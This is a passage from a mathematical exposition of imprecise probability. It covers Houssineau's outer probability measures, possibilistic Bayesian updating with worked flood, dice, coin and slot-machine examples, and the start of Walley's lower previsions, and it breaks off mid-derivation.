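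In practice we work with a parameter θ that summarises the state, such as the bias of the chosen die or the rise in sea level. Houssineau requires θ to be "sufficiently informative", which means that any two states with the same θ must give X the same probabilities. The planner's three bands fail this test if the chance of a flood under a middle rise also depends on whether the council has maintained the wall, because "middle" alone then doesn't determine a probability. The planner then has to add the wall's condition to θ or, if nothing is known about it, take the supremum of the flood probability over the wall's possible conditions.

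### A supremum of averages

Let φ(θ, X) be any bounded quantity that depends on the parameter and the random outcome, such as the cost of flood damage. If f is the possibility function for θ, the outer measure of φ is:

P̄(φ) = sup { f(θ) × E[φ(θ, X) | θ] : θ in Θ }

For each θ, we multiply the ordinary expected value of φ by the possibility of θ, and then we keep the largest product. For an event, φ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected value is the event's probability given θ. Houssineau calls the largest product in this case the credibility of the event.

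Suppose the chance of a flood in the year in question is 0.01 after a low rise, 0.05 after a middle one and 0.3 after a high one. With the planner's possibilities of 1, 0.7 and 0.2, the products are:

| Rise | Possibility | Chance of a flood | Possibility × chance of a flood | Possibility × chance of no flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| middle | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.665 |
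| high | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

A flood has credibility 0.06 and no flood has credibility 0.99. Subtracting the credibility of no flood from one gives a lower bound of 0.01 for a flood, so the planner's interval for a flood runs from 0.01 to 0.06.

An outer measure assigns 0 to the empty set, assigns an event at least as much as any of its subsets, and assigns a union at most the sum of the values of its component sets. P̄ also assigns 1 to the whole space, so Houssineau calls it an outer probability measure. The rule for unions holds because probabilities add for each fixed θ, and the supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema. Here the credibilities of flood and no flood sum to 1.05.

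If the planner knew that the rise would be in the middle band, f would be 1 for that band and 0 for the others. The formula would then reduce to an ordinary expected value, and a flood would have a probability of 0.05. At the other extreme, chance plays no part if the wall certainly fails after a high rise and certainly holds otherwise. The expected value of φ is then φ itself, and P̄(φ) is the supremum of f(θ)φ(θ). A flood gets credibility 0.2, which is the possibility of a high rise.

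*Improving Active Learning with a Bayesian Representation of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Thomas and Houssineau, 2024) works out what the joint measure implies for θ and X separately. For an event about only θ, the probabilities of all the random outcomes sum to 1, so the credibility depends only on f. For an event B about only X, the credibility is the supremum of f(θ) P(B | θ) over θ. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif call this supremum an upper probability when f already takes the data into account.

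For the coin that gave seven heads in ten tosses, the credibility of heads on the next toss is the largest value of θf(θ), which is about 0.714 and occurs at θ = 8/11. The credibility of tails is about 0.332, so the interval for heads runs from 0.668 to 0.714. This just excludes the 0.667 that Laplace's rule gives. The interval is very narrow for ten tosses because a bias far from 0.7 counts for less even when it would make heads more likely. For example, a bias of 0.8 still has a possibility of 0.75, but its product is only 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60.

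Houssineau also extends his other notion of expected value, the argmax, to the joint model by taking the best-supported θ and averaging over chance for that value alone. The planner would then put the chance of a flood at 0.01, as if the rise were certain to be low. When he compares the two notions on slot machines with unknown odds, he finds P̄ more useful for judging how large a reward is credible, because it accounts for the sizes of the rewards.

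### Why the order matters

With an ordinary joint distribution, we can average over θ first or over X first and get the same answer. A supremum and an average don't commute, so each order describes a different situation. Houssineau shows this with a fair die and a whole number from 1 to 6 about which nothing else is known. We add the number to the throw and ask about the total.

Suppose someone wrote the number down and sealed it in an envelope before the throw. We average over the throw n for each possible number θ, and then take the largest result:

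P̄(φ) = max over θ of { (1/6) × [φ(θ + 1) + … + φ(θ + 6)] }

Whatever the envelope holds, at most one throw produces a given total, so every total from 2 to 12 has credibility 1/6.

Now suppose someone sees the throw and then chooses the number. The maximum goes inside the average:

P̄(φ) = (1/6) × { max over θ of φ(θ + 1) + … + max over θ of φ(θ + 6) }

This person can turn a throw of 1, 2 or 3 into a total of 4, so 4 has credibility 3/6. They can turn any throw into a total of 7, so 7 has credibility 1.

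| Total | Number sealed before the throw | Number chosen after the throw |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 12 (each) | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 3 or 11 (each) | 1/6 | 2/6 |
| 4 or 10 (each) | 1/6 | 3/6 |
| 5 or 9 (each) | 1/6 | 4/6 |
| 6 or 8 (each) | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| 7 | 1/6 | 1 |

When the number is sealed, the credibilities of the totals sum to 11/6 and none of them reaches 1, so they form neither a probability distribution nor a possibility function. Houssineau remarks that a 7 is no more credible than a 2, but their lower bounds differ. Whatever number is in the envelope, exactly one throw makes 7, so a total of 7 has a probability of exactly 1/6. A total of 2 is impossible unless the envelope holds a 1, so its lower bound is 0. An even total has a probability of exactly 1/2 when the number is sealed. If someone instead chooses the number after the throw, they can make every total even.

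When the probabilities of X don't depend on θ and φ is never negative, the two orders satisfy an inequality:

sup over θ of { f(θ) × E[φ(θ, X)] } ≤ E[ sup over θ of { f(θ) × φ(θ, X) } ]

For any θ and any outcome, f(θ)φ(θ, X) is at most its supremum over θ. Its average is therefore at most the average of the suprema, even for the θ with the largest average. The largest average equals the average of the suprema if φ is a function of θ times a function of X. For example, "the number is even and the die shows a six" has credibility 1/6 in both situations.

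If a problem doesn't determine the order, Houssineau prefers the smaller value because it is more informative. This is sensible for a number in an envelope but risky if the unknown might depend on the outcome of chance. Suppose the planner doesn't know whether a town upstream will open its sluices, and the town may wait to see the storm before deciding. The smaller value assumes that the town has already decided, so the larger one is safer.

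### Belief functions

Choosing the number after the throw is a special case of a more general model. A random outcome x occurs first, and a possibility function f(· | x) then describes a fixed unknown ψ:

P̄(φ) = E[ sup over ψ of { f(ψ | X) × φ(ψ) } ]

Suppose each of these possibility functions is an indicator, equal to 1 on some set C(x) and 0 outside it. The supremum for an event B is then 1 if C(x) overlaps B and 0 if it doesn't, so the credibility of B is the probability that the random set C(X) overlaps B. The matching lower bound is the probability that C(X) lies inside B. In Dempster and Shafer's theory, these two probabilities are what Shafer called the plausibility and the belief of B.

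Houssineau and Ristić (2017), in *Sequential Monte Carlo algorithms for a class of outer measures*, give the example of someone who texts that they are about to see a film on Chapel Street in Melbourne. The street has three cinemas. If these have 500, 300 and 200 visitors on an average day, the probability that the person is in the largest one is exactly 0.5. The visitor numbers don't show where in the building the person is sitting, so the probability that they are in the front row of the largest cinema has bounds of 0 and 0.5. Without the visitor numbers, we would have to use a single possibility function equal to 1 throughout all three buildings, and each cinema would get bounds of 0 and 1. There can also be infinitely many sets. For example, a passive sonar measures a ship's direction with a random error but doesn't measure its distance, so each possible direction corresponds to a half-line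 of positions.

If every set contains a single value, the model is ordinary probability. If the sets are nested, the model gives events the same numbers as a possibility function, which is why *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models (2026)* describes possibility measures as "consonant" belief functions. For instance, the planner's possibilities came from weights of 0.3 on "low", 0.5 on "low or middle" and 0.2 on all three bands.

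For every event about the rise, it makes no difference whether the planner uses the possibility function or the weighted sets. But it does make a difference for a flood, whose chance varies from band to band. With the weighted sets, we take the highest chance of a flood in each set and average:

0.3 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.088

The supremum formula gave 0.06. Houssineau mentions such disagreements in his 2026 slides to explain why he doesn't treat outer measures as random sets. The disagreements also explain why he and Bishop define an outer measure by its values for functions φ, since its values for events don't determine its values for other functions.

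The larger figure, 0.088, is the probability of a flood when the low, middle and high bands have probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The planner may choose these probabilities if they treat each possibility as an upper limit on a probability. The credibility of 0.06 is therefore not the highest probability of a flood that the planner could accept, although Houssineau suggests reading credibilities in that way. He could reply that only one rise will occur, so there is no reason to average over three. But then 0.06 needs another interpretation, and it isn't obvious that it is coherent in Walley's sense.

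The slides also connect outer measures to Dempster's rule for combining evidence from two independent sources that each put weights on sets. The product of two sets' indicators is the indicator of their overlap, so each pair of sets contributes its overlap, weighted by the product of the two weights. Pairs with no overlap drop out, and we rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. For example, suppose a second expert puts 0.5 on "middle or high" and 0.5 on all three bands. The planner's "low" doesn't overlap "middle or high", so a weight of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 drops out. Rescaling leaves about 0.18 on "low", 0.29 on "middle", 0.29 on "low or middle", 0.12 on "middle or high" and 0.12 on all three. These sets are no longer nested, so the result is a belief function but not a possibility measure.

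*Augmenting Bayesian inference with possibility theory* (Houssineau, 2022) calls the result "fuzzy Dempster-Shafer theory" when the functions f(· | x) take values between 0 and 1 instead of being indicators.

### Updating keeps the form, but prediction may not

In the model where θ is fixed first, suppose new data have likelihood L(θ, x), which may depend on both the parameter θ and the random outcome x. Bayes' rule then updates the two parts of the model separately. Let L̄(θ) be the average of L(θ, X) given θ.

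1. The new possibility of θ is f(θ) L̄(θ), divided by the supremum of this product over all θ.
2. The new probability of x given θ is p(x | θ) L(θ, x) ÷ L̄(θ), which is ordinary Bayesian updating for each θ.

The result is again a possibility function together with a probability distribution for each θ, so the form is closed under updating. Suppose a friend looks at the sealed number and the die, and truthfully reports that the total is at least 10. The update gives:

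| Number in the envelope | Chance of a total of at least 10 | New possibility | Throws that remain, equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 4 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 6 |
| 5 | 2/6 | 2/3 | 5, 6 |
| 6 | 3/6 | 1 | 4, 5, 6 |

Totals of 10, 11 and 12 now each have credibility 1/3. Any two of them together have credibility 2/3, so the credibilities add up like probabilities. This is more precise than the report seems to justify. If the envelope holds a 4, the total is certainly 10. If we applied Bayes' rule to each possible number in the envelope without weighting those numbers, the probability of a total of 10 could be anywhere from 1/3 to 1.

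Prediction is harder. To predict the next state of a system, we need a second outer measure Q̄ that describes the next state given the present one, and we apply P̄ to the result:

P̄₊(φ) = P̄( Q̄(φ | ·) )

If the next step involves only chance, the calculation is a supremum followed by two averages, which merge into one, so its form is unchanged. In a model with no chance, two suprema merge in the same way. But we cannot merge the operations when fixed unknowns and chance alternate. Suppose that a player may add 1 to the total after the die has landed. For each number from 1 to 5 in the envelope, two throws can now lead to a 7, so the credibility of a 7 rises from 1/6 to 1/3. To calculate this, we need a maximum over the sealed number, an average over the throw and a maximum over the player's choice. Every further round of throwing and choosing adds two more operations.

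The direction of conditioning also matters. We can build the joint distribution of today's and tomorrow's states from today's distribution and tomorrow's given today, or from tomorrow's distribution and today's given tomorrow. Houssineau and Bishop show that the two methods generally give different results for outer measures. They mostly condition on the past, which suits tracking an object over time.

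Modellers can avoid much of this growth by choosing carefully what to treat as fixed. If only the starting point of a process is a fixed unknown and everything later is random, the form stays simple. Houssineau also keeps it simple when a radar operator doesn't know which return on each scan came from the aircraft, by treating the whole sequence of correct returns as one fixed unknown. Prediction and updating then both preserve the form. But the number of candidate sequences multiplies with each scan. With three returns on each of ten scans, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

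Linear models with normally shaped uncertainty are another tractable case. Houssineau works through one in which part of an object's state is random and part is fixed but unknown, and prediction again preserves the form. A Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking an object from noisy readings, would give the same estimates by treating everything as random. The extra work of treating the fixed part separately yields a score between 0 and 1 for how well each new reading agrees with the model.

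### Compared with a set of distributions

The planner's three flood chances already define a set of three probability distributions, one for each rise. Over this set, the probability of a flood ranges from 0.01 to 0.3. The outer measure gives the same range when f is 1 for every rise, but the planner's possibilities narrow it to 0.01 to 0.06. In his 2022 slides, which apply the method to collisions between objects in orbit, Houssineau notes that the weighted bounds always lie within those of the unweighted set.

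He answers the question more generally in his 2026 slides. A probability describes a random phenomenon, and a credal set describes a lack of information about which random phenomenon we face. An outer probability measure can describe any combination of random and fixed phenomena.

This contrast is too sharp if the combination is meant to be new, because sets of distributions can represent both situations in the die example. The set for the sealed number contains every joint distribution in which the die is fair and independent of the number. The set for the number chosen later keeps the die fair but also allows the number to depend on it in any way. The highest probabilities over these two sets equal the credibilities in the table of totals. The outer measure adds the possibility function, which grades the fixed states without making them random.

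In the abstract for his June 2026 talk to SIPTA, a society for research on imprecise probability, Houssineau argues that we should update and combine the outer measure itself, and derive probability bounds from it only when a task needs them. The planner's case shows why. If the possibility of a middle rise were 0.1 instead of 0.7, the interval for a flood would still run from 0.01 to 0.06. But if the planner then learned that the rise will not be low, the interval would become roughly 0.05 to 0.09 with the original possibilities. With the altered ones, a high rise would become the best-supported value and the credibility of a flood would increase to 0.3.

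## Learning about a parameter with a possibility function

When the planner learned that the rise would not be low, one candidate simply dropped out. Most data are less decisive and merely fit some candidates better than others. Let f(θ) be the possibility of θ before the data y arrive, and let the likelihood L(θ) be the probability of y if θ is the true value. The update for the joint model then reduces to:

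f(θ | y) = f(θ) L(θ) ÷ sup { f(t) L(t) : t in Θ }

As *Robust Bayesian inference in complex models with possibility theory* (2022) points out, this is Bayes' rule with a possibility function as the prior and a maximum instead of an integral in the denominator.

Suppose the planner hears of a sudden loss of ice that had a probability of 0.1 if the rise is going to be low, 0.3 if middle and 0.4 if high. The planner multiplies these probabilities by the possibilities of 1, 0.7 and 0.2 to get 0.1, 0.21 and 0.08, then divides by the largest product, 0.21. The new possibilities are about 0.48, 1 and 0.38, so a middle rise is now the best supported.

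### Seven heads in ten tosses

For the coin, we start from complete ignorance, f = 1. The likelihood of seven heads and three tails is θ⁷(1 − θ)³, so the posterior is the possibility function we have already used for this coin, which peaks at 0.7. Statisticians call it the relative likelihood because it is the likelihood of each bias divided by the highest likelihood.

| Bias | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
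|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.22 |

Of the values up to 0.5, 0.5 itself has the highest possibility, 0.44, so the possibility that the bias is at most 0.5 is also 0.44. The claim that the bias is above 0.5 therefore has possibility 1 and necessity 0.56. A Bayesian who starts with a uniform distribution gives that claim probability 0.89.

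Both numbers come from the same curve, since a uniform prior also leads to a posterior density proportional to θ⁷(1 − θ)³. The Bayesian measures the area under the curve, 11% of which lies at or below 0.5. The possibility of 0.44 is the height of the curve at 0.5, so it isn't affected by how much worse biases of 0.2 or 0.3 explain the tosses. The necessity of 0.56 is a weaker statement than the probability of 0.89, but it doesn't depend on a prior. The observer who started with the equivalent of nine heads and nine tails would reach a probability of only 0.77.

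The posterior also doesn't depend on why the tossing stopped. If someone had planned to toss until the third tail and got it on the tenth toss, the likelihood would have the same shape and each bias would have the same possibility. The plan does affect how often such statements are right, so it matters for calibration.

### Information that is neither lost nor created

Other rules could combine a prior with data, so Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif give two derivations of this rule. One adapts an argument that the economist Arnold Zellner published in 1988. Zellner treated inference as a process whose inputs are a prior and a likelihood, and whose outputs are a posterior and the overall probability of the data. He measured the information in each by averaging its negative logarithm, and showed that the total information in the outputs equals that in the inputs only under Bayes' rule.

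By Zellner's measure, every other rule loses information and no rule can create it. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif find this odd, because it means that someone who jumps to an overconfident conclusion has lost information, whereas most people would say that person had made some up.

Possibility functions allow a comparison at each value of θ, with no averaging. The derivation looks for a score S(a), the information carried by a possibility of a, that meets four conditions:

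1. A lower possibility has a higher score.
2. S(1) = 0, so a fully possible value carries no information.
3. S(ab) = S(a) + S(b), so independent pieces of information add up.
4. S is continuous.

Only multiples of −log a meet them all. If we use −ln a, the planner's original possibilities give information of 0 against a low rise, 0.36 against a middle one and 1.61 against a high one.

Let h be the relative likelihood, g the posterior that some rule produces, and c the supremum of f(θ)h(θ), which measures how well the prior and the data agree. Information is conserved if, for every θ:

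−log f(θ) − log h(θ) = −log g(θ) − log c

The only solution is g(θ) = f(θ)h(θ)/c, the possibilistic Bayes' rule. A rule creates no information if it gives every value at least this much possibility, and it loses none if it gives every value at most this much. After the news about the ice, for example, the possibilistic Bayes' rule gives 0.48, 1 and 0.38. A planner who reported 0.6, 1 and 0.5 instead would lose information, and one who reported 0.3, 1 and 0.2 would create some. Reporting 0.6, 1 and 0.2 would lose information at the first value and create some at the third.

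The derivation assumes the product rule. Condition 3 makes sense only if we combine independent pieces of information by multiplying possibilities, and Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif acknowledge that combining them with a minimum would lead to a different update. Once we accept the product, the conservation equation is just the logarithm of the update rule. It shows what the rule preserves, but it is not a reason to choose the product over the minimum.

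### Five axioms

The other derivation doesn't start from a product of prior and likelihood. It follows an argument about probabilities that Pier Giovanni Bissiri, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker published in 2016. The data enter through a loss ℓ(θ), a number that is larger the worse θ fits them. For the coin, minus the logarithm of the likelihood is a suitable loss. An update turns a prior possibility function and a loss into a posterior one, and it must satisfy five axioms:

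1. Sequence: updating on one loss and then on another gives the same result as updating once on their sum. Otherwise, the result could depend on the order in which the data arrived.
2. Restriction: if we discard some candidates and rescale the rest by division, it doesn't matter whether we do so before or after the update. The comparison between two candidates therefore can't depend on how well a third one fits.
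3. Monotonicity: increasing the loss for a set of candidates, and for no others, doesn't increase the possibility of that set.
4. Empty data: a loss that is the same for every candidate leaves the prior unchanged.
5. Shift: adding a constant to the loss makes no difference, so only differences in loss count.

Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif state the monotonicity axiom with a strict decrease, but their own rule violates it. If the set contains the most possible value and the extra loss is small, the possibility of the set stays at 1. The weaker wording above avoids this problem and agrees with the explanation in their appendix.

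The proof compares two candidates, a and b. By restriction and shift, the ratio of their posterior possibilities depends only on the ratio t of their prior possibilities and on the difference Δ = ℓ(a) − ℓ(b). Call it Φ(Δ, t). If there is a third candidate, the ratio of the first to the third must equal the ratio of the first to the second times the ratio of the second to the third:

Φ(Δ₁ + Δ₂, t₁t₂) = Φ(Δ₁, t₁) × Φ(Δ₂, t₂)

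Empty data leave the ratio at t, so Φ(Δ, t) must have the form g(Δ) × t. By the sequence axiom, g(Δ₁ + Δ₂) = g(Δ₁)g(Δ₂), and the only functions that satisfy this without ever increasing are g(Δ) = exp(−wΔ) for some constant w ≥ 0. Since the supremum has to be 1, the posterior is:

f(θ | y) = f(θ) exp(−wℓ(θ)) ÷ sup { f(t) exp(−wℓ(t)) : t in Θ }

If the loss is minus the log-likelihood and w = 1, this is the rule we started with. With w = 0, the rule ignores all data, and only the strict form of monotonicity would exclude it.

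This derivation is the more persuasive of the two because multiplication is now a conclusion rather than an assumption. Supporters of the ordinal version of possibility theory would still reject the restriction axiom, because it rescales by division and their version conditions without division.

### How strongly the data count

The constant w sets how strongly the data count, and neither derivation determines its value. With w = 2, the coin's ten tosses count like twenty tosses with fourteen heads, and the possibility that the bias is at most 0.5 is 0.19, compared with 0.44 for w = 1. With w = 1/2, it is 0.66. The posterior peaks at 0.7 in every case because the prior is flat.

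For a coin with independent tosses, w = 1 is the natural choice because each toss should count once. But a loss that doesn't come from a probability model has no natural scale. If the planner fits a straight line to tide-gauge records by minimising squared errors, without assuming a distribution for the errors, then measuring them in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the loss by 10,000. The effect of w = 1 therefore depends on the unit. With a flat prior, quadrupling w halves the width of the range of slopes whose possibility exceeds any given level.

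We cannot learn w from the data by choosing the value that makes prior and data agree best. As Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif put it, "one cannot learn how well one knows something". The measure of agreement is now c = sup f(θ)h(θ)^w. Because h(θ) is at most 1, h(θ)^w never increases with w, and so neither does c. Suppose the prior possibility function for the coin is proportional to θ⁹(1 − θ)⁹. After seven heads in ten tosses, c is 0.72 for w = 1/2, 0.59 for w = 1 and 0.45 for w = 2. The best agreement, c = 1, comes from setting w to 0, which means ignoring the tosses. With a flat prior, c is 1 for every w, so it gives no basis for choosing between values.

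A prior based on a penalty, such as one on steep slopes, has an adjustable strength too. The ratio of the two strengths determines where the posterior peaks, and increasing both by the same factor narrows the posterior without moving the peak. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif suggest choosing w by calibration, for instance by checking on held-back data how often the resulting ranges contain the right answer.

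### With many observations

In ordinary Bayesian statistics, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem describes what happens as data accumulate. The posterior becomes approximately normal, and the prior stops mattering. Hieu and colleagues proved a counterpart for possibility functions in 2025. Hieu, Houssineau and colleagues, in *Decoupling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties using Possibility Theory*, a conference poster, state it for independent observations from a single distribution in the model, under three conditions:

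1. The set Θ of candidate values is compact and convex. On a line, this makes it a closed interval of finite length.
2. The true value θ\* lies in Θ, and the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes the data most probable, converges to it.
3. The prior possibility function is continuous and positive near θ\*.

For a single parameter and a large number of observations, the posterior is then approximately a normal possibility function:

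f(θ | data) ≈ exp(−J(θ − m)²/2)

J is the observed information, which is minus the second derivative of the log-likelihood at the maximum-likelihood estimate. The centre m is θ\* plus the slope of the log-likelihood at θ\* divided by J, and it is close to the maximum-likelihood estimate. For seven heads in ten tosses, J is about 47.6, which is one divided by the coin's variance of 0.021. A normal curve centred at the estimate of 0.7 gives a bias of 0.5 a possibility of 0.39, while the exact value is 0.44. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, a bias of 0.68 is the same number of standard deviations below the peak, so the normal curve again gives 0.39, and the exact value is 0.395.

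The prior must be positive near the true value because a possibility of 0 stays 0 when multiplied by the likelihood. If an expert assigns possibility 0 to every bias above 0.6, those biases will still have possibility 0 after any number of heads.

With enough data, the shape of a suitable prior no longer matters, but Houssineau and colleagues stress that the posterior is always the same kind of object as the prior, either a possibility function or a probability distribution. A posterior possibility function and a posterior probability distribution assign different values to events even when both are normal curves with the same centre and variance. For example, the range within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre has a probability of 0.95 but a necessity of only 0.85. *Asymptotic efficiency of inferential models and a possibilistic Bernstein–von Mises theorem* (2024) contains a separate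 theorem for calibrated possibility functions.

### One play on a slot machine

Small samples show how quickly the rule moves away from ignorance. Houssineau considers a slot machine with N prizes whose chances θ₁, …, θ_N are fixed but unknown. A player who knows nothing about them assigns possibility 1 to every combination of chances. Winning the top prize on the next play then has lower probability 0 and upper probability 1.

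Suppose the first play pays some lesser prize i. The likelihood of this is θᵢ, so the posterior possibility of a combination of chances is also θᵢ. The upper probability of the top prize on the next play is the largest value of θᵢ × θ_N. Since the chances sum to at most 1, this is 1/4, reached when each of the two prizes has a chance of 1/2. A single play has narrowed the interval for the probability of the top prize from [0, 1] to [0, 1/4]. If the first play had paid the top prize, the interval would have become [3/4, 1].

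The upper probability of 1/4 doesn't depend on the number of prizes, unlike the probability from a uniform prior over the possible chances. With ten prizes, that prior gives the top prize a probability of 1/10 before the first play and 1/11 after a lesser prize. The upper probability also doesn't depend on which lesser prizes appear later. After k plays without the top prize, it is kᵏ/(k + 1)ᵏ⁺¹, which is about 0.15 for two plays and 0.035 for ten.

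This is very fast learning from weak evidence. Even a machine that pays the top prize nine times in ten would pay a lesser one on a tenth of plays, so one lesser prize does little to justify a bound of 1/4. The bound is low because the rule multiplies each candidate chance by its possibility before taking the supremum. A chance of 0.9 for the top prize now has possibility 0.1, so it contributes only 0.09. Walley's generalised Bayes rule omits this multiplication, so its upper probability would stay at 1.

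The size of the prizes also matters to a player. Let R be the top prize and r the prize from the first play. If prize i has a chance of t, the highest average comes from giving the rest of the probability to the top prize, so the upper expected reward is the largest value of:

t × (t r + (1 − t) R)

If r is at most R/2, the maximum is at t = R/(2(R − r)) and the upper expected reward is R²/(4(R − r)). If r is larger, the maximum is at t = 1 and the upper expected reward is r. Houssineau's paper gives the first formula as R/(4(R − r)), which cannot be right because it isn't an amount of money, and omits the case where r is more than R/2.

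Suppose the top prize is $100 and the first play pays $20. The upper expected reward for that machine drops from $100 to $31.25. Houssineau's player always chooses the machine with the higher upper expected reward, so they now try a second, unplayed machine, which is still at $100. If that pays $10, its upper expected reward drops to about $27.78 and the player returns to the first machine. Another $20 there lowers the first machine to about $23.15, and the player switches again. Houssineau notes the resemblance to established methods that choose by an upper confidence bound. The updating rule may be too quick to give a bound on probabilities, but here it leads to sensible choices about when to explore.

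### Is this likelihood inference under another name?

With f = 1, the posterior is the relative likelihood. Its peak is the maximum-likelihood estimate, its height at a particular value is the likelihood-ratio statistic for testing that value, and its curvature at the peak is the observed information. Houssineau and colleagues list all three matches as strengths, and they acknowledge that earlier authors, including Walley and Serafín Moral in 1999, had discussed functions of this form. Statisticians used the relative likelihood long before anyone called it a possibility function, so a critic could fairly ask what the new vocabulary adds.

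For a single parameter and a flat prior, using a possibility function adds little to the relative likelihood curve. The new step is to treat the highest relative likelihood in a set as the possibility of the whole set, which is why "at most 0.5" has possibility 0.44. Houssineau points out another advantage of starting from f = 1. It is a legitimate possibility function on any set, whereas a flat probability density has infinite total mass on an unbounded line.

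The rule also accepts informative priors, including ones that don't look like extra data. Suppose an expert is 0.8 sure that the coin's bias lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Biases in that range get possibility 1 and all others get 0.2. After seven heads in ten tosses, the posterior peaks at 0.6, and a bias of 0.7 has possibility 0.25. After 700 heads in 1,000, a bias of 0.7 has possibility 1, and c, the agreement between prior and data, is 0.2, the possibility the expert gave to biases outside the range. The critic can answer that multiplying a likelihood by a penalty and maximising is also an old technique, but here the penalty has an interpretation that doesn't depend on the data, and the height of the result at each value can be interpreted too, not just the location of the peak.

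Nuisance parameters are unknowns that affect the data but aren't of interest. Suppose some heads were recorded as tails, at an unknown rate ε between 0 and 0.2. The probability of a recorded head is then θ(1 − ε). Statisticians often remove such a parameter by maximising the likelihood over it, and the result is called the profile likelihood. Maximising is also the usual way to get the possibility of one quantity from a joint possibility function. Every bias from 0.7 to 0.875 now has possibility 1, because some allowed error rate makes it fit the record perfectly. The possibility that the bias is at most 0.5 is still 0.44, because recording errors of this kind only make low biases fit the record worse. The observer can be ignorant about ε and still use an informative prior for θ.

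Maximising over nuisance parameters can give wrong estimates when there are many of them. In an example that Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott published in 1948, an instrument with normal errors of unknown variance measures each of many objects twice. If we maximise over the true sizes of all the objects, the estimated variance approaches half the true variance as the number of objects grows. A possibilistic posterior with prior f = 1 peaks at the same wrong value. The Bernstein–von Mises result doesn't apply here, because it assumes a fixed number of parameters.

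The strongest answer to the critic is that updating is one part of a full calculus. The same f can also be transformed, combined with information from other sources, and combined with probability distributions through an outer measure. The likelihood can itself be a possibility function, which suits data that can't sensibly be called random, such as a clerk's remark that the bias is "about 0.6". The likelihood for such a report y might be exp(−(y − θ)²/2σ²), where θ is the bias and σ is the clerk's typical error. This works for learning θ but not σ, because the expression never decreases as σ grows, so the largest σ always fits best, however accurate the reports are. A normal probability density avoids this because it also contains a factor of 1/σ. Houssineau and colleagues conclude that learning a variance requires a probability density as the likelihood.

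## Walley's theory of lower and upper previsions

Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) starts from the prices a person would pay for something whose worth depends on an unknown value. Sets of distributions and a rule for learning follow from these prices and a few consistency requirements.

### Buying and selling prices

A gamble is a bounded function f that gives a gain or loss f(ω) for each possibility ω. We measure gains in units that are all worth the same to the person, which is roughly true of money when the stakes are small. Suppose someone offers the coastal planner three contracts on the rise in sea level, with these payoffs in thousands of euros:

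| Contract | low | middle | high |
|---|---|---|---|
| plot of seafront land | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| flood bond | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| shares in a pump maker | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The payoffs, and the prices below, come from Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, where the payoffs depend on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn.

The lower prevision E̲(f) is the supremum of the prices at which the person would buy f, and the upper prevision E̅(f) is the infimum of the prices at which they would sell it. The person may refuse to trade at exactly those prices. At prices in between, they may neither buy nor sell, which *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2009) describes as letting a person be undecided. Selling f for x is the same transaction as buying −f for −x, so E̅(f) = −E̲(−f), and the buying prices determine the selling prices. The lower and upper probabilities of an event are the lower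 and upper previsions of a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise.

A planner who knows nothing about the rise would pay at most 2 for the shares and sell them for no less than 4. These prices are vacuous, because they express no information. The buying and selling prices are equal when the person knows the chances. In *Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities*, Bradley (2012) describes an urn with 30 red marbles and 70 yellow ones. A reasonable person would pay up to 0.7 for a bet on yellow and has no reason to ask for more than 0.7 when selling it.

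### Sure loss and coherence

A purchase is itself a gamble, since buying the plot for 5 leaves the planner with 5, 0 or −5. Walley can therefore start from the set D of gambles that a person finds desirable, meaning that they would accept them. He requires that:

1. every gamble that is certain to gain is in D;
2. no gamble that is certain to lose is in D;
3. if f is in D, so is every positive multiple of f;
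4. if f and g are in D, so is f + g.

The lower prevision of f is then the supremum of the prices x for which f − x is in D. D contains slightly more information than the prices, because it also determines what the person does at the boundary. *Imprecise probability trees* (2008) calls sets of this kind the most general and powerful of Walley's models. *Conditioning Accept-Desirability Models in the Context of AGM-like Belief Change* (Coussement, De Cooman and De Vos, 2025) keeps separate sets for the gambles a person would accept and those they positively want, and extends the theory to measurements on quantum systems.

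Suppose the planner would pay up to 5 for the plot and up to 5.5 for the bond. Both contracts together cost 10.5 but pay only 10, 10 or 9, so the planner loses money whatever the sea does. Prices avoid sure loss if no such combination exists. For every finite list of gambles, with repetitions allowed, they must satisfy:

sup over ω of { [f₁(ω) − E̲(f₁)] + … + [fₙ(ω) − E̲(fₙ)] } ≥ 0

The planner now lowers the buying price of the bond to 4 and refuses to sell it for less than 6. These prices avoid sure loss but are still incoherent. Selling the bond for 5 would leave the planner with 5, 0 or −4, which is never worse than buying the plot for 5, so anyone willing to buy the plot at that price should also be willing to sell the bond for 5.

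Coherence rules out this kind of oversight. It requires that no combination of acceptable purchases justifies a higher buying price for a gamble than the stated one. (A selling price counts here as a buying price for −f.) If a person has prices for all gambles, coherence amounts to three conditions:

- E̲(f) ≥ inf f;
- E̲(λf) = λE̲(f) for every λ > 0;
- E̲(f + g) ≥ E̲(f) + E̲(g).

An ordinary expected value satisfies the last condition with equality. Buying prices may satisfy it with strict inequality because a gain on one gamble can offset a loss on another. The ignorant planner would pay nothing for the plot alone or the bond alone, since either could turn out worthless, but would pay 9 for the pair.

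### Extending the prices to a new gamble

The planner's buying prices of 5 for the plot and 4 for the bond also have consequences for the shares. To find the highest buying price they imply, we solve a linear programme, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. We look for the largest x for which there are multipliers λ₁, λ₂ ≥ 0 such that, in each of the three bands:

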